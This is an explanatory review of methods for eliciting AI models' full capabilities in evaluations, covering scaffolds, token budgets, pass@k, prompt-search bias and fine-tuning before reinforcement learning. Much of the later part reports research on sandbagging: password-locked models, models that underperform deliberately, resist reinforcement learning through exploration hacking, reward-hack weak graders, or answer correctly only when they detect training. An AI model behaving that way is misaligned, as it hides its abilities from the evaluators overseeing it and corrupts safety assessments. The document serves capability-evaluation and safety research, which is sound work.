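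More structure doesn't always improve accuracy or raise costs. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 22.6% of the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, about 23 percentage points below its best result. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 8.8 and 6.4 for the other two scaffolds, although the different browsing tools may explain some of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold had the lowest cost per correct answer at both difficulty levels and the highest accuracy on the harder questions. Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold, which is cheap and shows whether the main score depends heavily on the first choice.

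An evaluator's own team may not think of the best scaffold. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened AI tracks at two hacking competitions and paid $7,500 in bounties. AI teams finished in the top 5% of 400 teams in one competition and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other. These rankings don't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it, but they show what motivated outsiders can obtain for a small prize.

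### Larger token budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use, counting both what it reads and what it writes. A run that hits the limit counts as a failure even if the agent was making progress.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with much larger limits, which AISI ran with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. For about 8% of the tasks, AISI's agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more than older ones, which often stopped improving early.

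A larger token budget can also change estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model with a budget of less than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

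The gains are much less consistent outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five other benchmarks, with the same simple scaffold and ten runs per task. Most of the team works at AISI, and the follow-up above draws on the same results, so the two aren't independent evidence. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual token budget to a much larger one. The last column gives the gain from splitting the larger budget across ten short runs instead of one long one, counting a task as solved if any run succeeds.

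| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from ten short runs over one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
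| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

The small gains in software engineering partly reflect how large the usual budgets already were. AISI's follow-up reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. These results are compatible because most of the improvement comes before the budget reaches the upper end of the usual range. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. HealthBench scores barely improved with a longer run, even though the benchmark's usual budget is tiny. The models may have lacked the relevant knowledge, or the scaffold or the automated grader may have held the scores down.

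A larger token budget can't help an agent that loses track of its work. McFadyen and colleagues therefore used compaction, in which the model summarises earlier parts of the run once its context passes 130,000 tokens. An evaluator who raises the token limit without a similar method may see no gain and wrongly conclude that the model has reached the limit of its ability. The scaffold needs to work reasonably well before testing larger budgets can be very informative.

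One set of long runs gives the score at every smaller token budget, provided the logs record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. A run that succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under the smaller limit, which may not be true if it knows its budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on the agent's capability. If the score has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help in this setup, but a better scaffold might.

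AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would come to around $3,500 per model. To choose a budget, AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but estimating what a well-funded attacker could achieve requires a larger one, because some of the hardest tasks may only be solved with more tokens.

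### One success and reliable success

More attempts can raise a score in two ways. The evaluator can count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k, or use a procedure to choose one answer to submit. Pass@k measures whether a correct answer appears among the attempts, but people can use that answer only if they can recognise it.

If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, although each attempt still has only a 10% chance of success. The 65% figure is relevant to an attacker who can tell when an exploit has worked and can safely try again, but the 10% figure is the relevant one if the first failure would alert the victim.

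An average score can also hide this difference. A model that scores 50% with single attempts might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, so ten attempts at each task would still give 50%. Or it might have a 50% chance of solving each task, and ten attempts would raise its score to 99.9%. The evaluator can only tell these cases apart by running each task several times and reporting results by task.

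McFadyen and colleagues handle this by separating reach from reliability. A task is within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solve it, and reliability is the share of runs that solve such a task. Requiring two successes makes a task much less likely to count because of luck. A model that solves a task one time in ten would solve it at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, but at least twice only 8% of the time. For its cyber time horizons, AISI uses an 80% success rate, a stricter standard of reliability than the 50% in METR's main figures.

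When answers can be checked, selecting the best of many attempts can make a model's occasional successes usable. In one study that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a trained verifier rated 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem and submitted the best, which produced a gain above 26. Software tests and working exploits are good checks. Open-ended medical advice has no equivalent, so HealthBench's 28-point gain from ten short runs shows that there are better answers among the attempts, but not that a patient could identify them.

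McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit answers repeatedly within a single run, either with no feedback or with a message indicating whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 with it. When a question has a short answer, some of that extra gain may come from ruling out wrong guesses. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 12.7 points without it and 16.0 with it. Giving a model feedback is fair when the real user would also have it, as a programmer with a test suite does.

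Even the figures without feedback are somewhat inflated, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep correct answers.

Whether to spend a fixed token budget on one long run or several short ones depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook a single long one at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, this happened only between 5 million and 10 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten runs than with one. An evaluator who still uses last year's approach of many short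 attempts may therefore underestimate a newer model's capabilities.

### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score will make the model look better than it is, even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score should be about 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7% through luck alone.

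The evaluator has gained 7.7 points without finding a better prompt. With 100 equally good prompts, the expected best score would be about 62.5%. This effect matters more now that language models can write and test new prompts automatically. Testing each prompt on more tasks reduces it. With 400 tasks per prompt, the expected best score from ten prompts would be about 53.8%.

In practice, evaluators usually test every prompt on the same tasks, which also reduces the inflation. A score depends partly on whether the task set happens to be easy or difficult, and when the prompts share a set, this luck raises or lowers all their scores together. Suppose every prompt solves 40 of the 100 tasks, no prompt solves another 40, and each prompt has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. Only those 20 tasks create random differences between the prompts' scores, so the winner should score about 53.4%,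 which is still too high, but by less than half as much.

Testing every prompt on the same 100 tasks doesn't remove the luck in which tasks were drawn. If they happen to be easier than the ones the evaluator cares about, every prompt will score too high. The winning prompt may also contain advice that suits only these tasks. Running it again on the same tasks would correct for lucky attempts but not for either problem, so the evaluator has to score the winner on fresh tasks. The winner's expected score there is 50% if the ten prompts are equally good. If they differ, the search may well have found a better prompt, and the fresh score estimates how good it is.

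The same bias affects comparisons between scaffolds. Starace measured the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold. This difference will almost always be above zero, even if all three scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5.5's differences of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones could be largely chance, but the Anthropic models' differences of more than 20 points are too large for chance to explain.

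When there are few tasks, the set held back for the final score may be too small to give a precise result. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that might leave 25 for the final score, and at a success rate of 50% the standard error would be 10 percentage points. The score would be unbiased but too imprecise to detect most of the gains described in this section. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each set matters more. An evaluator with only 100 tasks could reasonably keep half for the final score and try fewer prompts.

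### AISI's protocol and a sensible order

In July 2025, AISI described a standard protocol for elicitation experiments, a checklist of best practices that it uses across its work on cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Besides the advice on failures, tools and prompts mentioned earlier, the protocol covers establishing a baseline, deciding what kind of analysis to do, running a pilot study and keeping test data from leaking into the tuning. The researchers also record attempts that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

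UK AISI's account lists prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, scaffolds and groups of models that critique one another, but it doesn't specify an order for trying them. It describes the norms for the more intuitive parts of the work as still changing. It also suggests that the methods should reflect who might misuse the model, since attackers differ in their skill at prompting and in how much computing they can afford. This is a reason to report results at several levels of elicitation.

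The protocol does set an order for using data. NAAIMES, which refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for details, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The evaluator explores two to five tasks by hand, then tunes prompts and settings on a larger set, and opens the final set only after tuning is finished. The guidance is mainly for automated question-and-answer tests, but NAAIMES says its practices also apply to many agent evaluations.

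AISI described a rough order for whole evaluations in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in 2024. Quick automated tests came first and took a few days. Elicitation tailored to the model came next, if the quick tests suggested a relevant increase in capability. This saves effort, but a model that needs a better prompt or scaffold might do poorly on the quick tests and never get the tailored elicitation that would provide one. AISI listed such false negatives as an open question.

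The evidence supports a loose order for the methods in this section. On the exploratory tasks, the evaluator should check that the model is running properly, clarify the instructions, set the reasoning effort and provide the obvious tools. Next, they can compare a simple scaffold with at least one alternative on the tuning set, adding worked examples if the answers still have the wrong form. The token limit for these comparisons should be close to the one planned for the final test, because the best approach can change with the limit, as it did on TerminalBench. A long search for the best prompt wording can wait, especially if the model may be fine-tuned later, since that can change which prompt works best.

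The evaluator then fixes the setup and runs each test task several times with a large budget. These runs are the most expensive part, but the evaluator can use their logs to calculate the success rate at every smaller budget, the share of tasks solved at least once, and how reliably the model solves them.

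## Fine-tuning on demonstrations, then on rewards

Once the setup works and the prompt is sensible, an evaluator with the necessary access can change the model's weights through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations or through reinforcement learning. Evaluators who use both usually start with demonstrations, mainly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows some of the time.

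### What each method needs

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator pairs each task with a good answer and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write that answer, token by token. The computing is cheap, but the demonstrations are often expensive because an expert has to write each one, or another model has to produce it and somebody has to check it. For the coding agent from earlier, a demonstration would be a whole transcript in which someone reads the files, runs the program, finds the fault and submits a fix that passes the tests.

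Models that reason before they answer need demonstrations that include the reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* warns that evaluators may eventually have no ordinary way to produce these demonstrations, because future models may reason in very idiosyncratic English, or in internal numbers instead of words.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a reliable way to score answers, but nobody has to know how to solve the tasks. This is useful when the model may be better than any available expert. The hidden tests would score the coding agent's answers. Reinforcement learning can be expensive because it takes many attempts. The 32,000 attempts in the earlier table are affordable when each is a short program, but at $10 each, the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, they would cost $320,000.

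### The password-locked experiments

It is hard to test an elicitation method on an ordinary model because nobody knows how well the model could have done. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this with password-locked models, which they trained to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They knew how well each model could do from its score with the password, and they then tried to restore that performance without using the password.

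The password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the examples with weak answers contained a decoy, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would respond only to the password. On three of the four main tasks, the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a very small model. The researchers first had to train it to imitate the strong answers, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task.

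| Task | Problems | What the model writes | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 3,837 | A program that passes tests | Nearly full recovery; a few demonstrations work almost as well as 512 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | A worked solution | Nearly full recovery; a few demonstrations work almost as well as 512 |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | An explanation of what is wrong with a program | Fast improvement, then a plateau well short of full recovery |
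| General knowledge (MMLU) | 15,439 | One letter of a multiple-choice answer | Nearly full recovery, but only with a few hundred demonstrations |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. UK AISI's auditing game later used single demonstrations too. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The way they built the models probably matters too, because a locked model has already learned two ways of answering and a demonstration only has to show which one the evaluator wants. A correct letter shows this less clearly than a page of correct mathematics, since the weak model could have guessed the letter.

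The plateau on code critiques had a different cause. The strong model for this task had learned partly through reinforcement learning, and the locked model couldn't imitate the reference critiques very well, although they were correct. Training on the strong model's own critiques instead brought performance very close to full recovery. A good demonstration therefore has to be both correct and easy for the model to produce. Successful runs from earlier stages of elicitation meet both conditions and require no extra work, as long as they come from the development set. However, they only cover tasks the model already solves occasionally.

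Poor demonstrations limited performance no matter how many the researchers used. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a mediocre model, outperformed it but often fell far short of their hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's Claude 3 evaluation, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Low scores in such an evaluation could reflect poor demonstrations rather than the model's limits.

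Evaluators often have good demonstrations for only some of the tasks they care about, perhaps the easy or harmless ones. Even so, training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. When a model had locks on both coding and mathematics, the effect also carried over from coding to mathematics, even if each subject had its own password. Results on MMLU varied more by subject.

These results are encouraging for supervised fine-tuning, but there are good reasons to think real hidden abilities will be harder to recover. The researchers trained the strong model specifically on each task, so the hidden skill was unusually prominent. They also added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, whereas in a toy task, very small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The locks may also have been slightly fragile. On two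 of the four tasks, training on the *weak* model's answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that almost any training disturbed the locks. This effect was much smaller than the effect of good demonstrations, however. Greenblatt and colleagues think their results are more informative about intentional sandbagging than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without any good demonstrations, scoring correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. In expert iteration, the model wrote one solution to each of 640 problems and trained on the best 64 before the next round. In the other main method, the model wrote two solutions to each problem and learned to prefer the correct one when the scores differed. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, but did much worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B was very bad.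 When the locked model produced random text without the password, there were no correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

Expert iteration depends heavily on how often the model is right at the start. If it is right 10% of the time, 640 attempts give about 64 correct solutions, enough to fill the training set. At 5%, only about half of the training set is correct. At 0.1%, each round gives less than one correct solution on average, and because the researchers broke ties at random, the rest of the training set is randomly chosen wrong answers.

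Real models may be a worse starting point than the locked ones. Pythia-1B had learned to imitate the strong answers, so even its bad answers had roughly the right style, and some attempts were correct. A model that hides an ability for some other reason, or that hasn't learned to use it, may never produce a correct attempt for training to reinforce.

### Why demonstrations usually come first

The same problem arises in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt out of eight succeeds. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets a value of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and the others slightly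 less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt gets a value of zero and the model learns nothing from them.

When each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.8% when p is 0.1%, and 34% when p is 5%. In 1,000 groups, or 8,000 attempts, a model with the lower success rate therefore has about 8 groups it can learn from, while a model with the higher rate has nearly 340.

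A brief round of supervised fine-tuning that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5% would therefore give reinforcement learning about 42 times as many useful groups at the start. Without demonstrations, the evaluator would need about 410 attempts per group instead of 8 to get the same 34% of useful groups. Even groups that large may not help with some tasks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with 190 problems on which a small mathematics model always succeeded or always failed in 512 attempts. In training on these problems, the reward had no effect, and the updates came mainly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

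Like fine-tuning on demonstrations, a better prompt can give a model a reasonable success rate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a prompt that only described the required format, 62.6% of the model's responses had the right format but just 0.08% were correct. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight responses would have consisted entirely of failures. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then contained a correct response to learn from. This is strong evidence for improving the prompt before any reinforcement learning, at least for a weak model. If the evaluator had started training with the first prompt, the training would have failed, and the evaluator could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do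 the mathematics.

Evaluators can estimate the share of useful groups from the repeated runs they did at the previous stage, but they need the results for each task. If the agent has a 30% chance of fixing each of 100 bugs, 94% of groups will be useful. If it always fixes the same 30 bugs and never fixes the other 70, its average success rate is still 30%, but no group is useful. In the first case, evaluators could reasonably skip demonstrations and go straight to reinforcement learning. In the second, demonstrations for some of the 70 unsolved bugs would help much more than further attempts.

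The share of useful groups also changes during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, recommends recording the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other measurements look normal. Easy tasks stop contributing once the model solves them every time, and the hardest ones may never have contributed. The guide suggests giving partial credit or using an algorithm that rejects unanimous groups. Partial credit can reward wrong answers, though. In the password-locked experiments, a score from GPT-3.5 made learning to code somewhat faster, but performance eventually got worse because the programs with the highest scores weren't always correct.

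Useful groups are necessary for progress but don't guarantee it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) looked at 156 problems on which a model barely improved during reinforcement learning. These problems produced useful groups in an average of 2.14 steps per training run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems. But each produced a useful group in at least one of the five runs, and 35 had at least as many as the average problem that the model did learn, yet still improved slowly. An evaluator who sees a flat reward curve despite plenty of useful groups should look for a different explanation, and shouldn't assume that more attempts will solve the problem.

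The most direct evidence on order in the password-locked experiments comes from a test in an appendix. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained models on a few solutions from Pythia-7B, which was better than Pythia-1B but still far from good, and then used reinforcement learning. The first stage helped a lot, and the combination often reached high correctness in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. It worked best to stop the supervised stage earlier than the validation score suggested, though they don't establish why. A likely reason is that further imitation of mediocre answers improves the score slightly but makes the model's attempts less varied, so fewer good ones turn up during reinforcement learning. If so, an evaluator who tunes each stage for its own best score will get a worse final result than one who tunes the first stage for how well the model does after the second.

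Training can also switch between the two methods depending on the task. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes a training method that adds correct solutions from a stronger teacher model only for problems where all of the student's attempts failed. This would be a sensible way for an evaluator with limited access to experts to decide which demonstrations to request. It requires a stronger teacher or an expert who can solve those problems, and there may not be one for the most capable models.

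### When nobody can check the answers reliably

The scores discussed so far have been correct. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) studies what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the model and can't tell whether the model's work is good. Ryd and colleagues trained a model to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to recover its real performance with demonstrations and scores from weaker models.

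Supervised fine-tuning alone recovered nearly the full performance when the supervisor was moderately weaker than the model, but not when it was much weaker. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which the model earns higher scores without doing better work. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked reliably. According to Ryd and colleagues, training on the weak demonstrations disrupted the model's sandbagging, and reinforcement learning could then elicit the rest of its ability.

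The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the experiment in more detail. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when its system prompt told it to, which it did in up to 90% of cases. This team knew how the other team would train the model and could prepare. The other team had GPT-4o-mini as a weak supervisor, Llama 3.1-8B as a very weak one, and ten verified answers.

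The Decoder reports that fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of the model's performance, but fine-tuning on Llama 3.1-8B's recovered only 40% on mathematics. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised recovery to between 88% and 99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B's answers. Reinforcement learning alone produced no real gain in nearly all of the mathematics runs, because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers. It also failed when the team used only the ten verified answers for scoring, because the scores were correct but the model never produced right answers to reinforce.

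Most evaluators score their tasks with tests or answer keys, where a convincing but wrong answer earns no credit, so the reward hacking result is most relevant to tasks that a language model grades, such as long answers about laboratory work. The failure with verified answers is closer to the usual situation, but ten tasks are very few for reinforcement learning, and it would be useful to repeat the experiment with several hundred.

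Another result in The Decoder's article suggests that the second stage is less important. Supervised fine-tuning on the ten verified answers alone recovered 83% to 99% of performance, almost the same range as both stages together with a very weak supervisor. This agrees with the password-locked experiments, in which a few good demonstrations were also very effective. An evaluator who can obtain ten correct solutions should probably fine-tune on them first, then check whether reinforcement learning adds enough to be worthwhile. The two-stage sequence is most valuable when nobody can provide correct solutions, which may become more common as models improve.

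The sequence also depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could tell, it sometimes performed well in training and sandbagged in deployment. With the very weak supervisor, The Decoder reports that recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the benefit of the supervised stage by teaching the model to answer correctly only in training.

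The training tasks should therefore have the same system prompt, format and tools as the final test. This requirement is less strict for measuring a capability than for deploying the model, because a model that solves new problems during training has shown the capability, whatever it does later, provided the evaluator can verify the solutions. The evaluator should record performance on new problems in the training format as well as the score on the final test. A large difference could mean that the model recognises the test, but a mismatch in tools or format could also cause it. This check isn't possible when the supervisor can't judge the answers, which is the situation Ryd and colleagues studied.

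Their models were artificial in some of the same ways as the password-locked ones. They sandbagged because of a system prompt and a narrow round of training, and the tasks were short, single-step questions. A model that sandbagged on long agent tasks would have many more chances to do so subtly, and its supervisor would find each instance harder to notice. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the behaviour it would reward, and that supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples quickly recovered the suppressed abilities.

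Jang's models and Ryd's both support using demonstrations as a precaution, even when the success rate looks high enough for reinforcement learning. A few demonstrations take little effort to add, and with them the model doesn't have to find the right behaviour by itself. This argument is strongest when the demonstrations are correct. If the available demonstrations are much worse than the model's own best attempts, and the scoring is reliable, an evaluator could reasonably try reinforcement learning both with and without the supervised stage.

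### Editing activations instead of training

For evaluators who have the weights, the reference-grafting method of Le and colleagues seems like a natural step before training. It recovered nearly all of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models. It requires no weight updates or correct answers, but it does need examples of the model behaving honestly.

The method starts by running the model on the same questions in an honest condition and a sandbagging condition. At selected layers, the researchers take the average activations in each condition and calculate the direction from one to the other, v. An activation h has a coordinate along this direction, which is the dot product h·v. Grafting replaces that coordinate with its average value in the honest condition, t, and leaves everything else alone:

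h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

In one small model, the coordinate was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply about 61% of the way along, at roughly +31. This explains why some simpler edits fail. Setting the coordinate to zero moves it only 29% of the way, so the model stays locked. In models whose unlocked value was near zero, the same edit often worked well.

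Two to five pairs were enough to find the direction, and they didn't have to come from the task being evaluated. A direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also restored hidden knowledge about hazardous biology. An evaluator could therefore collect the honest examples on harmless questions.

But the honest examples have to involve the same kind of sandbagging. A direction from a model that sandbags because of its prompt recovered about 0% in a model with a trained lock. In the main experiments, the honest examples came from running the locked model with its password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Estimating the direction without the password reduced recovery to about 28%, which is better than a random direction but far below fine-tuning. Le and colleagues call the honest reference "the crux" and don't claim to have solved how to obtain one.

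*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* offers a partial solution. The study measures how strongly activity varies together across attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different parts of a text. When a model sandbags, the activity of heads in the same group varies together less strongly. The researchers found the heads with the largest drops and set their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. On Mistral-24B, which was instructed to underperform, this raised MMLU accuracy from about 24% to 53%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 22%. A version with trainable edits to the selected heads reached 71% but needed demonstrations, so it is a small form of fine-tuning.

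Finding the heads also requires an honest condition. For models with a trained lock, the researchers used a prefill instead of the password. They wrote the first few words of the model's reply to commit it to answering correctly. This recovered part of the hidden ability, and they treated the result as an approximation of honest behaviour. Here, a simple prompting technique has to come before the edit because it provides the data for it.

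The table gives accuracy, rounded to whole percentages. The first two columns are MMLU scores for models instructed to underperform, and the last is for a password-locked version of Mistral.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | Password-locked Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No elicitation | 24 | 27 | – |
| Prefill | 31 | 68 | 57 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 16 | 73 | 58 |
| Random noise in the weights | 33 | 56 | 16 |
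| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 68 | 64 | 28 |
| Trained edits to selected heads | 71 | 70 | 52 |

No method was best for all three models, and the methods that need more resources didn't always score higher. Prompting with five worked examples beat every kind of training on Qwen3-32B and the locked model, but on Mistral-24B it scored worse than no elicitation. An evaluator who skipped prompting would have missed the best results for the first two models, and one who stopped at prompting would have missed most of Mistral-24B's ability.

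Supervised fine-tuning does surprisingly badly here compared with the earlier experiments. The study used only four demonstrations for the first two columns, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on the same kind of multiple-choice question. The results also varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 points on Qwen3-32B. The trained edits were much more stable, which makes them attractive to an evaluator with few demonstrations. The study's largest comparison used sixteen demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the edits would still be better with several hundred.

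These edits are of limited use as an early step because they need an honest reference. If a model sandbags because its prompt tells it to, the evaluator can get an honest reference by changing the prompt, but that already solves the problem. If the model has a trained lock, the evaluator first has to find something that makes it behave at least partly honestly. The attention-head study relied on a prefill for this, and removing the selected heads added almost nothing. Prefill alone gave 57.0% on the locked model in the table, and removing the heads as well raised this to 57.6%. On a second locked model, removing them made no difference. Once prompting has produced a few honest answers on harmless questions, an evaluator could still use grafting to see whether the same change raises scores on dangerous ones, but there is no good evidence so far on how well this works without the password.

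Some locks also resist this kind of edit altogether. Le and colleagues tested a model with a defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's activations whenever it runs without the password. Grafting recovered nothing, and fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the lost performance. On another team's circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% or more of the multiple-choice performance, but much of the model's text was incoherent. Recovery was 35% if only coherent answers count. Evaluators who try these edits should read some of the output before trusting a multiple-choice score.

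Adding random noise is the only method in this group that needs no honest reference, demonstrations or training. Small random changes to the weights may damage the sandbagging before they damage the ability itself. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2025) recovered the full performance of a 120-billion-parameter Mistral model in a setting where it underperformed without being told to. Later results are much less consistent. In the attention-head study, noise helped three of the four models instructed to underperform on MMLU and slightly hurt the other. Le and colleagues found that noise recovered between 0% and 3% on the eleven password-locked models.

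An evaluator who has the model's weights can try adding noise to them before collecting demonstrations, since this takes little effort. A clear rise in the score is a good reason to suspect that the model is sandbagging, because random damage should normally make a model worse. A flat or falling score is very little evidence either way, because noise often failed to expose models that were known to be sandbagging, so the evaluator should still fine-tune as planned.

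## How the order changes the measured score

Evaluators rarely try every combination of methods. They usually pick the best option at each stage and drop the others before moving on, so the final score depends partly on what the setup already included when they made each choice.

### Choosing a prompt before repairing the tools

Suppose an evaluator compares two prompts for the coding agent while one of its tools has a bug. Prompt A tells the agent to read the code carefully. Prompt B tells it to run the program after every change, so the agent calls the faulty tool more often. The figures below are invented.

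| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in healthy runs | 50% | 60% |
| Runs lost to the bug | 40% | 60% |
| Measured score before the repair | 0.6 × 50% = 30% | 0.4 × 60% = 24% |
| Measured score after the repair | 50% | 60% |

An evaluator who chooses a prompt before repairing the tool will keep A and end at 50%, while one who repairs the tool first will keep B and end at 60%. Both have fixed the bug by the end, so their final transcripts look normal, and a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the lower score comes from discarding B.

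If the bug ruined the same share of runs under both prompts, both scores would fall but B would stay ahead. The ranking changes only when the bug ruins a larger share of the better prompt's runs. If A loses 40% of its runs, B falls behind once it loses more than half of its own. This is a realistic worry because agents that use more tools or take more steps have more chances to hit a fault. In Starace's comparison of scaffolds, for example, the server errors mostly affected the two more structured ones.

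Fine-tuning can make this kind of mistake harder to reverse. In most successful runs from the broken setup, the agent will have happened to avoid the faulty tool, so a model trained on those runs may keep avoiding the tool after it is repaired.

### How much each method seems to add

As in the hundred-bug example, the credit each method gets depends on the order. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent scores 30% with neither a better prompt nor fine-tuning, 40% with the prompt, 55% with fine-tuning and 58% with both. The prompt adds 10 points if the evaluator applies it first and 3 if it comes second. Fine-tuning adds 25 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second.

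The interaction is the difference between the combined gain and the sum of the separate gains:

interaction = both − prompt − fine-tuning + neither = 58 − 40 − 55 + 30 = −7

The separate gains of 10 and 25 points would have taken the agent from 30% to 65%, but it reached only 58%, so the interaction was −7 points. A negative interaction often means that the methods overlap, perhaps because both get the agent to check its work before submitting. A positive one means that each method makes the other more effective. A negative interaction is harder to interpret when scores are near 100%. Two methods that each raise a score from 80% to 95% must have a negative interaction, because the combined score can't reach 110%.

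To measure the interaction between two methods, the evaluator needs to run a two-by-two experiment that tests the model with neither method, with each alone, and with both, keeping the tasks, tools, number of attempts and token budget the same. Applying the methods in sequence already provides every score except that of the second method alone. If the first method was an improved prompt and the second was fine-tuning with that prompt, getting the missing score requires another training run with the original prompt.

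The interaction is also harder to measure precisely than a single score because it combines the noise of four scores. With 100 independent runs per combination, its standard error in this example is about 10 points, so an interaction of −7 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs per combination, the standard error is about 3 points. Using the same tasks for all four combinations reduces the noise further.

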